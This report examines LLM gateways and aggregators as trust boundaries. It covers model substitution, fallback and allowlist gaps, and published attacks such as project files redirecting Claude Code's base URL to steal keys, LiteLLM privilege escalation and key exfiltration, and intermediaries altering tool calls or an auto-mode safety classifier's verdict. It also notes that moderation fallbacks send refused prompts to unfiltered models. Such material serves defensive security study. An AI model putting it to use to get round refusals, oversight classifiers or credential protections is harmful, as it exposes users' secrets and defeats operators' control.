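# Inference aggregators and routing gateways for language models as trust boundaries: model aliases, fallback order and unexpected providers

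## The path of a model request and who can read or change it

Most programs that use a large language model send text over the internet to an *inference provider*, the company whose machines run the model. They do this through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and replies between programs. The provider may be the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a hosting firm that serves models whose weights anyone can download. Often an *intermediary* between the program and the provider receives the request, chooses where to send it and passes the reply back. A *gateway* is intermediary software, and usually the user's own organisation runs it and writes its forwarding rules. An *aggregator* is a commercial service that offers many models from many inference providers through one account and one interface. Resellers buy access and sell it on. Researchers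 also use "router", "relay" or "proxy" for all of these.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists four reasons for using a router: key management, routing across models, lower cost and a fallback when something fails. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who tested 20 relays in *What the Middleman Delivers*, add convenient payment and access to models that are unavailable in the user's region.

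OpenRouter, an American aggregator, says that in 2026 it handles more than 300 trillion tokens a month (a token is the word fragment that models read and write) and has over 10 million users, more than 80 providers and more than 500 models. In December 2025, *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) put it at over 5 million developers, 300 models and 60 providers. The paper also said the platform had once handled roughly 10 trillion tokens a year, which is about what it handles in a day at the 2026 rate. These are the company's own figures, and the user count is uncertain because OpenRouter's home page also mentions 4.2 million users, next to its count of apps. There is no comparable total for gateways inside companies or for small resellers, though *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of thousands of installations of the most widely deployed open-source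 router template.

### One request, field by field

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a program that calls a language model in a loop, to fix a failing test. The agent tells the model which tools are available, runs the tool calls that the model returns, and includes the results in the next request. In this example, a model request goes from the agent to a gateway run by the developer's company, then to an aggregator, then to an inference provider, and perhaps on to another company whose capacity that provider resells.

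The *base URL* is the web address to which the agent sends its model requests. Whoever controls the agent's configuration can change it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` sets this address. If it points to a gateway, Claude Code treats the gateway as Anthropic's API and "can't tell which upstream you forward to", according to Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol*, a guide for gateway operators. The variable redirects only model requests. A few other checks, such as the safety check on a web domain before the agent fetches a page, still go straight to Anthropic, so contact with Anthropic in a network log is not evidence that Anthropic's models are answering.

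The *key*, a secret string that identifies who is asking and who pays, is replaced along the route. In the setup described in Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway*, each developer holds a credential issued by the gateway, and the gateway holds one credential for the organisation's account with the provider. The gateway checks the developer's credential, then forwards the request under the organisation's. An aggregator makes the same swap with its own key. Whoever runs the model therefore sees only the account of their immediate customer and has no direct way to learn who sent the original request.

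The *model name* is a short text such as `openai/gpt-4`. Each intermediary looks the name up in its own table, so the name can refer to a different model at every hop. Anthropic requires a gateway to map each name that developers use to an upstream model. A request to OpenRouter may leave the name out, in which case OpenRouter uses the account's default model.

The *messages* hold the conversation so far: standing instructions from whoever built the agent, the developer's request, the model's earlier replies and the output of tools. In the usual design, the model keeps nothing between requests, so the agent resends the whole conversation each time. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a second request that contains the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's tool call and the tool's output. By the tenth step of the example, every intermediary has received the source files the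 agent opened, including any passwords in them, and the results of the commands it ran.

The *tool definitions* give each tool's name, description and input schema. The model learns from them what it may ask for, and every intermediary can also see from them what the agent is able to do.

The reply in the example is a *tool call*, structured output that specifies something for the agent's software to run, such as a command that installs a missing package. It passes back through the same companies in reverse order, and the agent executes it on the developer's machine. The tool call comes with an identifier, the reason the model stopped, token counts and, as in the request, a model name. OpenRouter's *Create a chat completion* defines the model name field as a string, described as "Model used for completion". Nothing connects this string to any weights, so an intermediary that served a cheap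 model can write the name of an expensive one there. An agent that logs which model it used is therefore recording what the nearest intermediary wrote. Wu and colleagues accordingly treat both the returned name and the invoice as under the relay's control.

### Why encryption protects each hop separately

This traffic is normally encrypted with transport layer security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS protects only one connection between two machines. The agent encrypts the request for the router at the base URL. The router decrypts it, because it has to read the model name and replace the API key, and then opens a new encrypted connection to the next machine. The whole interaction is therefore readable text inside the router for as long as the request lasts, which Xie and colleagues call a machine-in-the-middle "by design". An internet carrier's equipment, by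 contrast, passes on data that it cannot decrypt.

The TLS certificate check does not help either, because it only shows that the agent has reached the address in its settings, which is the intermediary's. Stricter variants, in which both sides present certificates, verify who is at the other end of one connection but not what happened beyond it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the upstream model.

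Anthropic's API can detect some changes that a gateway makes to a request. It checks whether the earlier "thinking" text in a conversation still belongs with the instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and Anthropic warns that a gateway that rewrites any of these can cause a rejection. The check runs at the provider's end and covers only requests, not responses. When a request fails the check, Claude Code removes the old thinking text and tries again, so the developer may well see nothing unusual. A gateway that made the same edit to every request would presumably pass the check.

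A request can pass through several intermediaries before it reaches a model. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) retells an example from Liu and colleagues in which a developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller uses a second-tier aggregator, which routes through OpenRouter, which sends the request to a model host. All four have the full text, but the developer configured only the reseller's address and cannot see the other three. If any of the four alters the reply, those that receive it afterwards have no way to notice. Wu and colleagues point out that the final response may reveal a problem without showing which intermediary caused it.

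Even a large aggregator may not know the full route a request takes. After researchers found in November 2026 that some inference providers had mishandled prompts, OpenRouter wrote in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it was checking network paths for cases where requests may be going on to third parties, which suggests it did not already know of all such cases.

Intermediaries also read and rewrite requests and responses as part of their normal service, which makes abuse harder to recognise. Relays convert one API format to another and reuse cached answers. OpenRouter drops request settings that the chosen model does not support, translates each model's reason for stopping into a common vocabulary, and offers add-ons that repair malformed output or compress long prompts. According to OpenRouter's *Router Metadata*, a response by default shows none of the steps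 its router took, but a client can request a record of them with an extra header. That record helps a client find unexpected routing when the intermediary is honest, but the intermediary writes both the record and the model name, so a dishonest one could falsify either.

### Trust boundaries and four different outcomes

A *trust boundary* is a point in a system where data passes from one party's control to another's, so anyone relying on the data must either check it or trust it. Every hop in the example is one. The company's own gateway requires the least trust because the company can inspect the software and its settings, though the developer using the agent may never have seen either. At the aggregator, the company has to rely on a contract instead of inspection. The developer may not know that there are any boundaries beyond the aggregator.

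Wu and colleagues assume that whoever runs a relay can see and alter traffic in both directions, decide which model answers and with what generation settings, and misstate the model's name or the number of tokens used. They also assume that the operator may behave differently depending on the account, the prompt, or whether the request looks like a test. Xie and colleagues assume a similar adversary but an honest inference provider. Trusting the provider is reasonable in a study of routers, but it is a large assumption when an aggregator has picked the provider from several dozen firms and the user has never heard of the provider.

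Four things can go wrong along this route, and it pays to keep them apart.

- *Another model answers.* This is model substitution. It can happen by design, as with a fallback that the user accepted, by mistake, or to save money. When it affects only a fraction of requests it is partial substitution.
- *The named model answers on an unexpected host.* The weights may be the right ones, while the settings, the price, the data policy and the country are not what the user had in mind.
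- *An intermediary alters the right output on the way back.* The model wrote one command and the agent receives another.
- *An unexpected party reads or keeps the prompt.* The answer can be perfect in every respect.

These can occur together. An unexpected host is nearly always an unexpected reader as well. But none of them implies the rest, and a test for one can miss the others. A relay can store every conversation while returning correct answers, and it can edit the answer from the model the user requested. The symptoms also overlap. If an intermediary adds its own instructions to the prompt, the right model may answer so differently that it looks like a substitute. For this reason, Wu and colleagues decline to infer from a drop in accuracy which model ran.

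### Why the identity of the model matters for safety

Safety test results and monitoring thresholds set for one model don't automatically apply when a different model answers a request. An evaluation measures how often a particular model does something harmful when given certain instructions and tools. Refusals depend on how the developer trained that model. Engineers set the threshold for an alarm on suspicious output using the scores that one model's normal output receives, and another model's normal output may score higher or lower overall.

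Sending even a small share of requests to a different model can matter more than that share suggests. In a hypothetical case, a company finds that its chosen model complies with 2 of every 100 harmful requests, but an intermediary sends one request in ten, without telling the company, to a cheaper model that complies with 40 of every 100. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 in 100, nearly three times the tested figure. Substitution can also distort evaluations, because a researcher who tests a model through an aggregator may publish a result about a model that answered only some of the questions.

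A router can change the request even when the model stays the same. In an example from OpenRouter's description of router metadata, compression shortens a conversation from 42 messages to 30. If a safety instruction was in the part that was cut, the model never received it. Anthropic does not audit other companies' gateways and does not support using them to route Claude Code to non-Claude models. This policy does not technically prevent such routing, because Claude Code cannot detect what is behind the base URL.

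With a chatbot, a person may still catch the wrong or badly behaved text that results, but an agent acts on what it receives. Xie and colleagues note that a coding agent executes tool calls with the developer's own authority, which usually includes running shell commands and installing packages. Changing one word in an install command is enough to bring in a different package while leaving the call valid in form. Liu and colleagues caught some routers making this kind of change in practice.

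Traditionally, a human approves each command, but agents increasingly run without this safeguard. In auto mode, Claude Code submits actions to a classifier through another model request, and Anthropic's guide for gateway operators indicates that these requests can pass through the gateway too. If so, whoever controls the gateway could in principle alter both a command and the classifier's verdict on it. A rule that runs on the developer's own machine, such as a block on installing unlisted packages, avoids that problem. But as Crosley observes, a local rule has no original to compare the command with, so it can check only whether the command looks dangerous.

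## What routing documentation says about aliases, fallbacks and filters

A request can reach an unexpected model or host even when every intermediary works as documented. An unread default or two settings that interact badly can cause this without an attacker or a dishonest reseller. Routing rules also change. OpenRouter replaced its default routing between mid-October and late November 2026, so even a developer who read the documentation carefully before then may be relying on outdated information.

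### How OpenRouter chooses a host

Several companies often host the same model. Each company offers it through one or more *endpoints*, and each endpoint has its own price, settings and data policy. OpenRouter chooses an endpoint for every request unless the developer decides otherwise.

Under the old default, OpenRouter first set aside providers with significant outages in the last 30 seconds. It then picked one of the cheapest remaining providers at random, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. If three stable hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens and all three count as cheap enough, their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the hosts about 73%, 18% and 8% of first attempts, so more than a quarter of requests start at a host other than the cheapest. In OpenRouter's own version of the example, the $2 host has just had outages and comes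 last, and the $1 host is nine times as likely as the $3 host to get the first attempt.

Nobody outside the company can calculate the current shares this way. OpenRouter now compares providers on effective price, speed, the wait before the first word, how often they reject requests for lack of capacity, how often they fail, and whether their tool calls are well formed. It measures these from recent traffic, so the shares can shift within minutes. Providers close to the best get most of the requests, but OpenRouter still sends a few real requests to those it ranks far behind, so that it can notice if they improve.

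The new default may well suit agents better than the old one. In March 2026 OpenRouter stopped weighting providers by price for a few popular tool-calling models, and it reported that tool-call errors fell by 88% on GLM-5 and 80% on GLM-4.7. But OpenRouter's article on failover describes the inverse-square rule, so a developer who finds that article first will plan around the wrong default.

### Filters, preferences and the gap between them

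A developer can override the default with a `provider` object in the request. These are the fields that matter most for who answers.

| Field | Effect | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `order` | Tries the listed providers first, in sequence | Any other provider, once the listed ones have failed |
| `only` | Limits the request to the listed providers | Default routing among them, if several host the model |
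| `ignore` | Excludes the listed providers | Every other provider |
| `allow_fallbacks: false` | With `order`, stops after the listed providers; without it, uses only the top-ranked endpoint | With `order`, private endpoints that the account can reach |
| `require_parameters: true` | Excludes providers that do not support every setting in the request | Any provider that does |
| `quantizations` | Limits the request to endpoints with the listed numerical precision | Any host at that precision |
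| `data_collection: "deny"` | Excludes providers that collect user data | Errors in OpenRouter's knowledge of their policies |
| `zdr: true` | Limits the request to endpoints with zero data retention | "Safety Retention" endpoints, unless the account settings exclude them |
| `sort` | Ranks providers by price, throughput or latency instead of by the default | Any provider, in that ranking |

The difference between `order` and `only` is the easiest to get wrong. Setting `order: ["anthropic"]` states a preference, so if Anthropic's endpoint fails, OpenRouter tries providers the developer didn't list. With `only: ["anthropic"]`, the request fails instead. In one of OpenRouter's examples, a request for Mistral Small 3.2 lists OpenAI first and DeepInfra second. OpenAI does not host that model, so OpenRouter skips it, tries DeepInfra, and then falls back to its normal list. An `order` list therefore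 restricts nothing if none of the providers on it host the model.

Setting `allow_fallbacks` to false makes `order` behave much like `only`. Used alone, the setting gives each request one attempt, at whichever endpoint ranks first at that moment, so the next request may go to another company.

A single provider name can also match several endpoints. `google-vertex` matches Google's endpoints in every region. DeepInfra offers Gemma 4 31B as both `deepinfra/fp8` and `deepinfra/turbo`, and a filter that lists only `deepinfra` lets the router choose between them. The "fp8" refers to *quantisation*, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, sometimes reducing quality. By default, OpenRouter accepts every precision.

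Unless the `require_parameters` filter is on, a host may ignore settings it does not support, such as temperature, which controls randomness. OpenRouter prefers hosts that support tools and structured output when the request uses them. If none of the model's hosts support the feature, OpenRouter sends the request anyway and the host ignores the setting.

OpenRouter's privacy filter `data_collection` defaults to "allow", which admits providers that store prompts and may train on them. OpenRouter describes its labels for providers' policies as "not a definitive source". The meaning of another privacy filter, `zdr`, has changed. In October, OpenRouter said that `zdr: true` sends a request only to endpoints with a zero data retention policy. By late November, it also counted Safety Retention endpoints as eligible. These may keep any prompt or response to prevent abuse, but they don't train on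 it. To exclude them, the account holder has to choose "ZDR only" in the privacy settings or in a guardrail, an account-level rule. A program written in October with `zdr: true` could therefore send prompts to a host that retains them, even if nobody edited the program. Researchers have used planted credentials to test whether hosts keep their promises about data.

### Provider failover and model fallbacks

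OpenRouter can recover from a failed request in two ways. *Provider failover* sends the request to another host of the same model, and it is on unless the developer turns it off. *Model fallback* sends the request to a different model, and it happens only if the developer supplies a list called `models`. OpenRouter says fallback is optional because only the developer can decide to let another model answer.

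According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, once a fallback list exists, any error can trigger it by default, including an overlong prompt, a rate limit, an outage or a moderation flag. The article on failover makes an exception for malformed requests, which return an error without trying a fallback. A bad answer that arrives with a success code does not trigger a fallback either.

Moderation is the fallback trigger with the clearest safety consequences. OpenRouter suggests falling back to an unfiltered model when a filtered one refuses, so a second model can answer a prompt that the first refused. The sample list in *Model Fallbacks* has the latest Claude Sonnet first and `gryphe/mythomax-l2-13b`, a 13-billion-parameter community model, second. A developer who copied that list to handle outages would also be sending flagged prompts to the second model. This applies only to refusals that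 arrive as errors, because OpenRouter treats a refusal in ordinary text as a successful reply.

The gap in capability between the requested model and the fallback can be just as large. In a lesson on fallbacks from Real Python, a programming tutorial site, a script requests GPT-5 but gets an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably because GPT-5 was not on the free plan. The viewer can tell because the script prints the model's name. The only other clue is what the presenter calls a "very wishy-washy answer".

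Two further settings can override the order of the model list. Normally OpenRouter tries every host of the first model before it moves to the second. If a developer sets `partition` to "none" inside `sort`, OpenRouter ranks the hosts of all the models together and sends the request to the fastest or cheapest, whichever model it runs. If the developer has also stored their own OpenAI key with OpenRouter but no Anthropic key, a request that lists Claude first can go to GPT-5 mini, because OpenRouter prioritizes hosts for which it has the developer's key.

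OpenRouter accepts a `fallbacks` field in the same form as Anthropic's SDKs, but handles it by its own rules. It switches models on rate limits and downtime as well as refusals, and doesn't invoke Anthropic's server-side fallback feature. Code moved from Anthropic's base URL to OpenRouter's may therefore switch models in situations where it didn't before.

### Gateways that translate names

LiteLLM is gateway software that an organisation can run itself. Each entry in the model list of its *YAML configuration* pairs a public name, which programs send, with the model, address and key that the gateway uses upstream. The sample file has two entries named `gpt-6.1-sol`, one for an Azure deployment in Europe and one for a deployment in Canada. LiteLLM spreads requests over both because they share a public name. The `model_group_alias` setting redirects requests from one name to another, and the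 sample uses it to send every request for `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-6-luna`.

Entries under one name can be different models. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* gives an example in which a group called `chat` has `gpt-6-luna` as first choice and `gpt-6.1-sol` as backup. A program that asks for `chat` could get either model, and an agent's developer might not know that.

The configuration file may not show the whole table either. Administrators who turn on database storage can add models through a web interface. A model added there under an existing name joins the rotation with the one in the file. For most other settings, the file has taken precedence over the database since LiteLLM version 1.103.0, whereas the database took precedence in earlier versions. Anyone who audits a route by reading the file needs to know the software version and whether the database is in use.

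When a call still fails after its retries, LiteLLM tries other model names in the order the operator listed. It has separate lists for content-policy errors, overlong prompts and all other errors, and a `default_fallbacks` list covers failures that have no rule of their own. One sample configuration runs the model `zephyr-beta` at local addresses and falls back to an OpenAI model. With this setup, prompts that normally stay on the operator's machine go to an outside company when the local model keeps failing.

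The substitute model may also lack part of the conversation. Providers return some reasoning in encrypted form for the client to send back on the next turn, and a different provider cannot decrypt it. LiteLLM drops the encrypted reasoning, though it sometimes keeps a readable summary, so the substitute model continues an agent's task without the full reasoning behind the earlier steps.

AI Gateway, which the network company Cloudflare hosts, works similarly. The developer lists providers in order in the request, and, according to Cloudflare's *Fallbacks*, the gateway moves to the next one after an error or a time limit the developer has set. In Cloudflare's example, a request goes first to the company's own Workers AI service and then to OpenAI. Because of the time limit, a slow provider can change which model answers even if it never fails.

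### Routing inside the agent

Some of the model selection happens before the request leaves the developer's machine. In Claude Code, `opus`, `sonnet`, `haiku` and `fable` are aliases, and the model each one selects depends on where the agent sends its requests. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists `sonnet` as Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own API, Sonnet 4.6 on Claude Platform on AWS, and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Software updates also change the aliases. On Anthropic's API, `opus` has gone from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 over successive releases. A developer who wants to stay on one version has to give the model's full name or fix the alias with a variable such as `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_OPUS_MODEL`.

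Administrators can restrict the choice with an allowlist, `availableModels`. It is less strict than it may appear, in several ways that Anthropic documents:

- An entry such as `claude-opus-5` also permits Opus 5.5, as soon as Claude Code supports it. Administrators can demand exact matches or block particular models, but versions before 2.1.283 ignore both of those settings.
- The allowlist alone doesn't cover the "Default" choice in the menu. That takes a second setting, `enforceAvailableModels`, or a rule that blocks the model in question.
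- In sessions on Anthropic's Fable models through other companies' platforms, the classifier that vets commands in auto mode can fall back to Opus without consulting the allowlist.

The filter can cause a model substitution. If a developer asks for a blocked model during a session, Claude Code rejects the request. If a startup option names a blocked model, Claude Code shows a warning and starts the session on the default model. If an agent in a team requests a blocked model, Claude Code runs that agent on another model without reporting the change.

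Claude Code also has two fallback systems of its own. The first switches to a model from a list of up to three when the main one is overloaded or unavailable, and each switch lasts for one turn. The second applies when a safety classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5 or a Fable model. Claude Code reruns the request on Opus 4.8 if the flag is for cybersecurity, or on Opus 5 if it is for biology, and the session stays on the older model until the user switches back. The first request can trigger this because it includes project notes and the state of the code repository. A researcher evaluating the newest model on a repository full of security material may therefore be evaluating Opus 4.8 for most of the session, though a notice in the transcript records the switch.

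Anthropic notes that the base URL variable "changes where requests are sent, not which model answers them", but the new address determines whose table translates the model name. LiteLLM's *Use Claude Code with Non-Anthropic Models* gives instructions for running Claude Code on Gemini and GPT models through a LiteLLM gateway. A developer can check for a gateway with the `/status` command, which, according to Anthropic, shows a base URL only if someone has set one. Organisations can also lock the address, though this controls only the first hop. With `allowedProviders` set to `["customEndpoint"]`, Anthropic says, Claude Code refuses any session that points elsewhere, including directly at Anthropic.

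Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research, passes its filters to OpenRouter. Nous Research's *Provider Routing* describes six of OpenRouter's fields but omits `allow_fallbacks`, `quantizations` and `zdr`. Users can set different rules for each model. The filters do not affect direct connections or Nous Portal, the company's own gateway, which decides routing centrally. They cover only the main conversation and one kind of summary. Users separately configure side tasks, including compression, in which a model summarises the conversation so far. A user who has limited the main conversation to one trusted host may therefore be sending much of the same text to another host.

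### How correct settings combine badly

Each of these settings works within its own product, but problems arise when one product makes a decision that another product's settings were supposed to control.

Take a company that wants its developers to use only Claude Opus 4.8.

1. An administrator puts `claude-opus-4-8` on the Claude Code allowlist and sets the base URL to the company's LiteLLM gateway.
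2. A developer selects that model. Claude Code compares the name with the list and accepts it.
3. The gateway's operator, perhaps during a shortage months earlier, has mapped the public name `claude-opus-4-8` to something else, or has added a second deployment under it.
4. LiteLLM translates the name and forwards the request. Nothing compares the translated name with the allowlist.

The filter checked a label before it was fully resolved. Claude Code has the same gap internally. Its `modelOverrides` setting translates Anthropic's model names into a cloud platform's identifiers, and Anthropic says that the allowlist checks the original name, not the identifier. Since version 2.1.200, Claude Code has ignored developers' own overrides for names given directly at startup if the organisation manages the allowlist. This stops a developer from redirecting a permitted name in that way, but it doesn't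 guard against an administrator's mistake. A reliable check would have to run after the last translation, which the company doesn't control when requests go through an aggregator.

A fallback can also bypass a filter. Suppose a Hermes user sets `only: ["anthropic"]` for OpenRouter and adds Nous Portal as a backup, which is one of the examples in Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*. If Anthropic's endpoint rejects requests for lack of capacity, OpenRouter has no other permitted host and returns the error. Hermes retries and, if that fails, sends the conversation to Nous Portal without the filter. The model can change along with the host, because the backup entry names its own model. A stricter filter makes this more likely because it leaves OpenRouter fewer hosts to try before Hermes switches to the backup.

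Fallbacks are harder to notice when both the client and the gateway have them. A developer might give Claude Code a fallback list with Sonnet after Opus, while the gateway's operator has set `default_fallbacks` to a cheaper model. If Opus fails, the gateway calls the cheaper model and returns a successful reply. Claude Code receives no error, so it neither switches to Sonnet nor shows a notice. The fallback closest to the failure runs first, so the developer's list, the only one the developer can see, is used only if the gateway returns an error.

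Different errors can also trigger the two fallback lists. Claude Code doesn't change models when it hits a rate limit, but LiteLLM's general fallbacks do cover rate limits. A developer willing to wait out a rate limit on Opus may therefore get another model immediately, because the gateway handles the error before it reaches Claude Code. If the agent's list has two models, the gateway's list has two for each of those, and the aggregator has three hosts per model, one prompt has up to 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible destinations.

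### What a small share of stray calls does to a long run

Suppose that each of an agent's calls has an independent 2% chance of reaching a host that its user did not intend. The probability that all 50 calls in a run reach intended hosts is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The run therefore has about a 64% chance of reaching at least one unintended host, although the expected number of such calls is only one.

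Calls in a run are not really independent, however, because OpenRouter keeps follow-up requests in a conversation with the same provider while that provider's *prompt cache* still holds the processed form of the earlier text. The main reason is presumably cost, since switching providers loses the discount for cached text, which Nous Research puts at roughly 75 to 90%.

If one draw at the start of a run chose the host for all 50 calls, the chance of reaching an unintended host would fall from 64% to 2%. The expected number of calls to unintended hosts would still be one per run, because all 50 calls would go to one in 2% of runs. Actual runs fall between these two cases, because the cache can go cold while the agent waits for a person or a slow test, and an error can force a move to another host. A run with five separate draws would reach an unintended host with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about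 10%.

Staying on one host is better for confidentiality, because one stray call near the end gives the unintended host nearly the whole conversation, and this happens in 2% of runs instead of 64%. But it also makes the problem harder to find. A developer who inspects every call of a few test runs would soon see scattered stray calls, but could easily go through 30 or 40 clean runs before the first one that went entirely to the wrong host. The 64% is probably too high where outages cause the stray calls, because outages tend to affect many calls at once and leave other runs alone.

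### What pinning costs

*Pinning* restricts a request to one named provider or model version, so the request fails if that one is unavailable. To pin both on OpenRouter, a request needs an `only` filter with a full endpoint name such as `deepinfra/fp8`, an exact model name instead of an alias whose target changes, such as `~anthropic/claude-sonnet-latest`, and no list of fallback models. If a gateway sits in front of OpenRouter, its aliases and fallbacks must also be prevented from switching the model or provider.

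Excluding providers reduces availability. OpenRouter warns that each excluded provider leaves one fewer place to recover, and recommends leaving failover on unless a compliance rule or a contract with a provider requires otherwise. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in this advice, since failover is much of what it sells, but a simple calculation supports it. If a host fails 1% of calls at random and the agent doesn't retry, about 39% of 50-call runs hit a failure. Adding a second, equally reliable host as a fallback lowers that to about 0.5%, provided the two hosts fail independently.

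The benefit is smaller than those numbers imply. Hosts often fail at the same time, for instance when demand for a new model rises everywhere. Many rate limits can also be resolved by waiting a minute and retrying, without a second host. Failover between hosts also doesn't help when the aggregator itself goes down, as OpenRouter did for about 50 minutes in August 2025 because of a database outage.

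When an agent's call fails, the failure is visible and mostly causes delay. A reply from an unintended model may do more harm and go unnoticed. This is a good argument for pinning the model version and accepting the interruptions when a safety evaluation or monitoring threshold applies only to that model. Teams can be more flexible about hosts. They can test two or three separately and put them in an `only` list, which keeps most of the benefit of failover without sending requests to an untested host.

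Nous Research applies a similar rule to scheduled jobs in Hermes. A job that the user has pinned to a provider or model fails if that route fails, while unpinned jobs inherit the fallback list.

### What records the route

Most of these products leave some trace of what they did, though a developer often has to know where to look.

| Product | Record | What it identifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRouter | `model` field in the response | The model that answered, which also sets the price |
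| LiteLLM | `x-litellm-model-id` response header | The entry in the gateway's model list that handled the call |
| LiteLLM | `original_model_group` and `attempted_fallbacks` in its spend logs | The name first requested and the number of fallback attempts |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | `cf-aig-step` response header | The provider that processed the request successfully |
| Claude Code | A notice on screen, and `modelUsage` in the results of scripted runs | The model in use, as far as Claude Code can tell |

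LiteLLM's spend logs are the most useful of these for an audit because they record both the requested name and the name of the model that served the request. In LiteLLM's example, a request for `gpt-6-luna` ends up at `claude-fable-5`, and the log row shows both names and one fallback attempt. The gateway overwrites any values a client supplies for these fields. The fields are blank in rows from before LiteLLM added the feature, so a search of old logs may miss fallbacks.

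Claude Code's notices about model changes only help if someone sees them. Anthropic says that neither the startup screen nor `/status` shows the fallback list, so users first see a sign of it in the notice that appears when a switch happens. In scripted runs with JSON output, Claude Code suppresses its warning that an older model name now leads to a newer model, so the script has to read `modelUsage` instead.

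Each intermediary logs only its own decision, so even an accurate log can be incomplete. LiteLLM can log that it sent a request to OpenRouter, but its model entry does not identify the host that OpenRouter chose. OpenRouter's `model` field doesn't name the host either, and users must send an extra header to get the fuller routing record. Comparing logs from different companies helps somewhat. For example, when users route requests through OpenRouter with their own provider key, the provider's usage page should count the same calls, giving them a record that OpenRouter did not write.

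## Vulnerability and incident reports: routes changed without the operator's knowledge

A gateway's logs can be accurate and still mislead its operator if somebody else has changed the settings. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found several ways to make such changes in Claude Code and LiteLLM. They usually published a flaw after the maker had fixed it, so their reports explain well how an attack works and what it requires. The reports contain much less information about whether anyone used it.

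### A project file that redirected Claude Code

Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file in the project folder, so that a team can share one configuration. Anyone who can add files to the project can therefore change settings on other people's machines. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, showed in *Caught in the Hook* that the file could change the base URL.

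When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Donenfeld and Vanunu sent its traffic through a proxy on their own machine and saw several requests leave before they had answered the question. The requests appeared to contain file names from the project and recent commit messages, the notes that developers attach to their changes. Every request also carried the full API key. An attacker could have published a project whose settings file directed these requests to the attacker's server, and anyone who opened it in Claude Code would have sent their key there, even if they then answered "no" to the trust question.

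Debian's *CVE-2026-21852* reproduces the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. That entry and Anthropic's advisory, which The Hacker News (2026) quotes, give the same order of events. The Hacker News also gives a severity score of 5.3 out of 10. Donenfeld and Vanunu apply the word "critical" to this flaw and two others together, and those two let a project file run commands on the developer's machine.

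A key stolen through one developer's mistake could still expose a whole team's files, because keys in Anthropic's API can belong to a shared workspace. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that any key in a workspace could delete its files and upload new ones. The API doesn't let users download uploaded files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which the API treated as Claude's output and let them download.

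Check Point reported the problem on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it about two months later, in version 2.0.65. Claude Code now sends nothing until the developer has approved the project. The fix, as Check Point describes it, does not stop a project from setting the base URL. A developer who approves a project without reading its settings file could presumably still send a whole session to a stranger's server. That server could forward each request to Anthropic and return the real answers, so the session would seem normal. An organisation that locks the base URL centrally avoids this.

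Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that developers think of such files as metadata and rarely review them as carefully as code. An attacker could include one in a proposed change to an existing project or publish a useful-looking project that contains one. Check Point demonstrated the leak on its own machines and does not describe any victims.

### Changing the address behind a model's name

Someone who can edit an entry in a LiteLLM gateway's model list can keep the public name and change the upstream address to their own server's. Programs would continue to request the same name, and an allowed-model filter would continue to accept it. The attacker's server would receive every prompt sent to that model, probably together with the provider key that LiteLLM attaches. It could answer with a cheaper model, or forward the request to the real one and keep a copy. LiteLLM's spend log would show the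 expected model name and no fallback attempts.

Administrators can edit these entries as part of their normal work, so an attacker with administrator access needs no further flaw to change them. Some gateways give this access to anyone. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports that the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6%, or about 295, accepted a default administrator key or required no key at all. If the operator had set up no authentication, LiteLLM treated every visitor as an administrator, a default that it has since changed. The scan could not cover gateways inside company networks, which may well be better protected, and some of the gateways that appeared open may have been decoys run by other security firms.

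Other flaws let people with ordinary accounts take over a gateway. According to PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)*, the function for changing the gateway's configuration did not check whether the caller was an administrator. Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reports that Check Point's researchers found even a read-only account was enough. The researchers also described CVE-2026-59823, which let attackers redirect a gateway's requests to their own server and collect the provider keys.

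Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a third way in, which combines two mistakes. A LiteLLM key can carry a list of the functions it may use. The list was supposed to restrict the key, but LiteLLM also treated it as granting permission and let users write it themselves. An ordinary user could therefore create a key that reached every function. LiteLLM also let users edit the role field in their own account records, so the same user could then become an administrator. Each check relied on an earlier one to block unauthorized users.

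The oldest flaw let a program redirect its own request without changing any stored setting. If the request included an upstream address, LiteLLM forwarded it there with the company's OpenAI key. In 2024 LiteLLM began rejecting requests that contained such an address. But Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* explains that the check covered only the top level of the request. An address one level down still worked in the gateway's connection test, which lets developers verify a model's settings. In Zenity's laboratory, one test call made LiteLLM send its administrator key to an outside server and report that the test had succeeded. The attack redirects only the attacker's own call, but the attacker can then use the administrator key to change the route for everyone.

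| Flaw in LiteLLM | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2024-6587 | The ability to send a model request | The gateway's OpenAI key, sent to an address of the attacker's choice | Version 1.44.8 |
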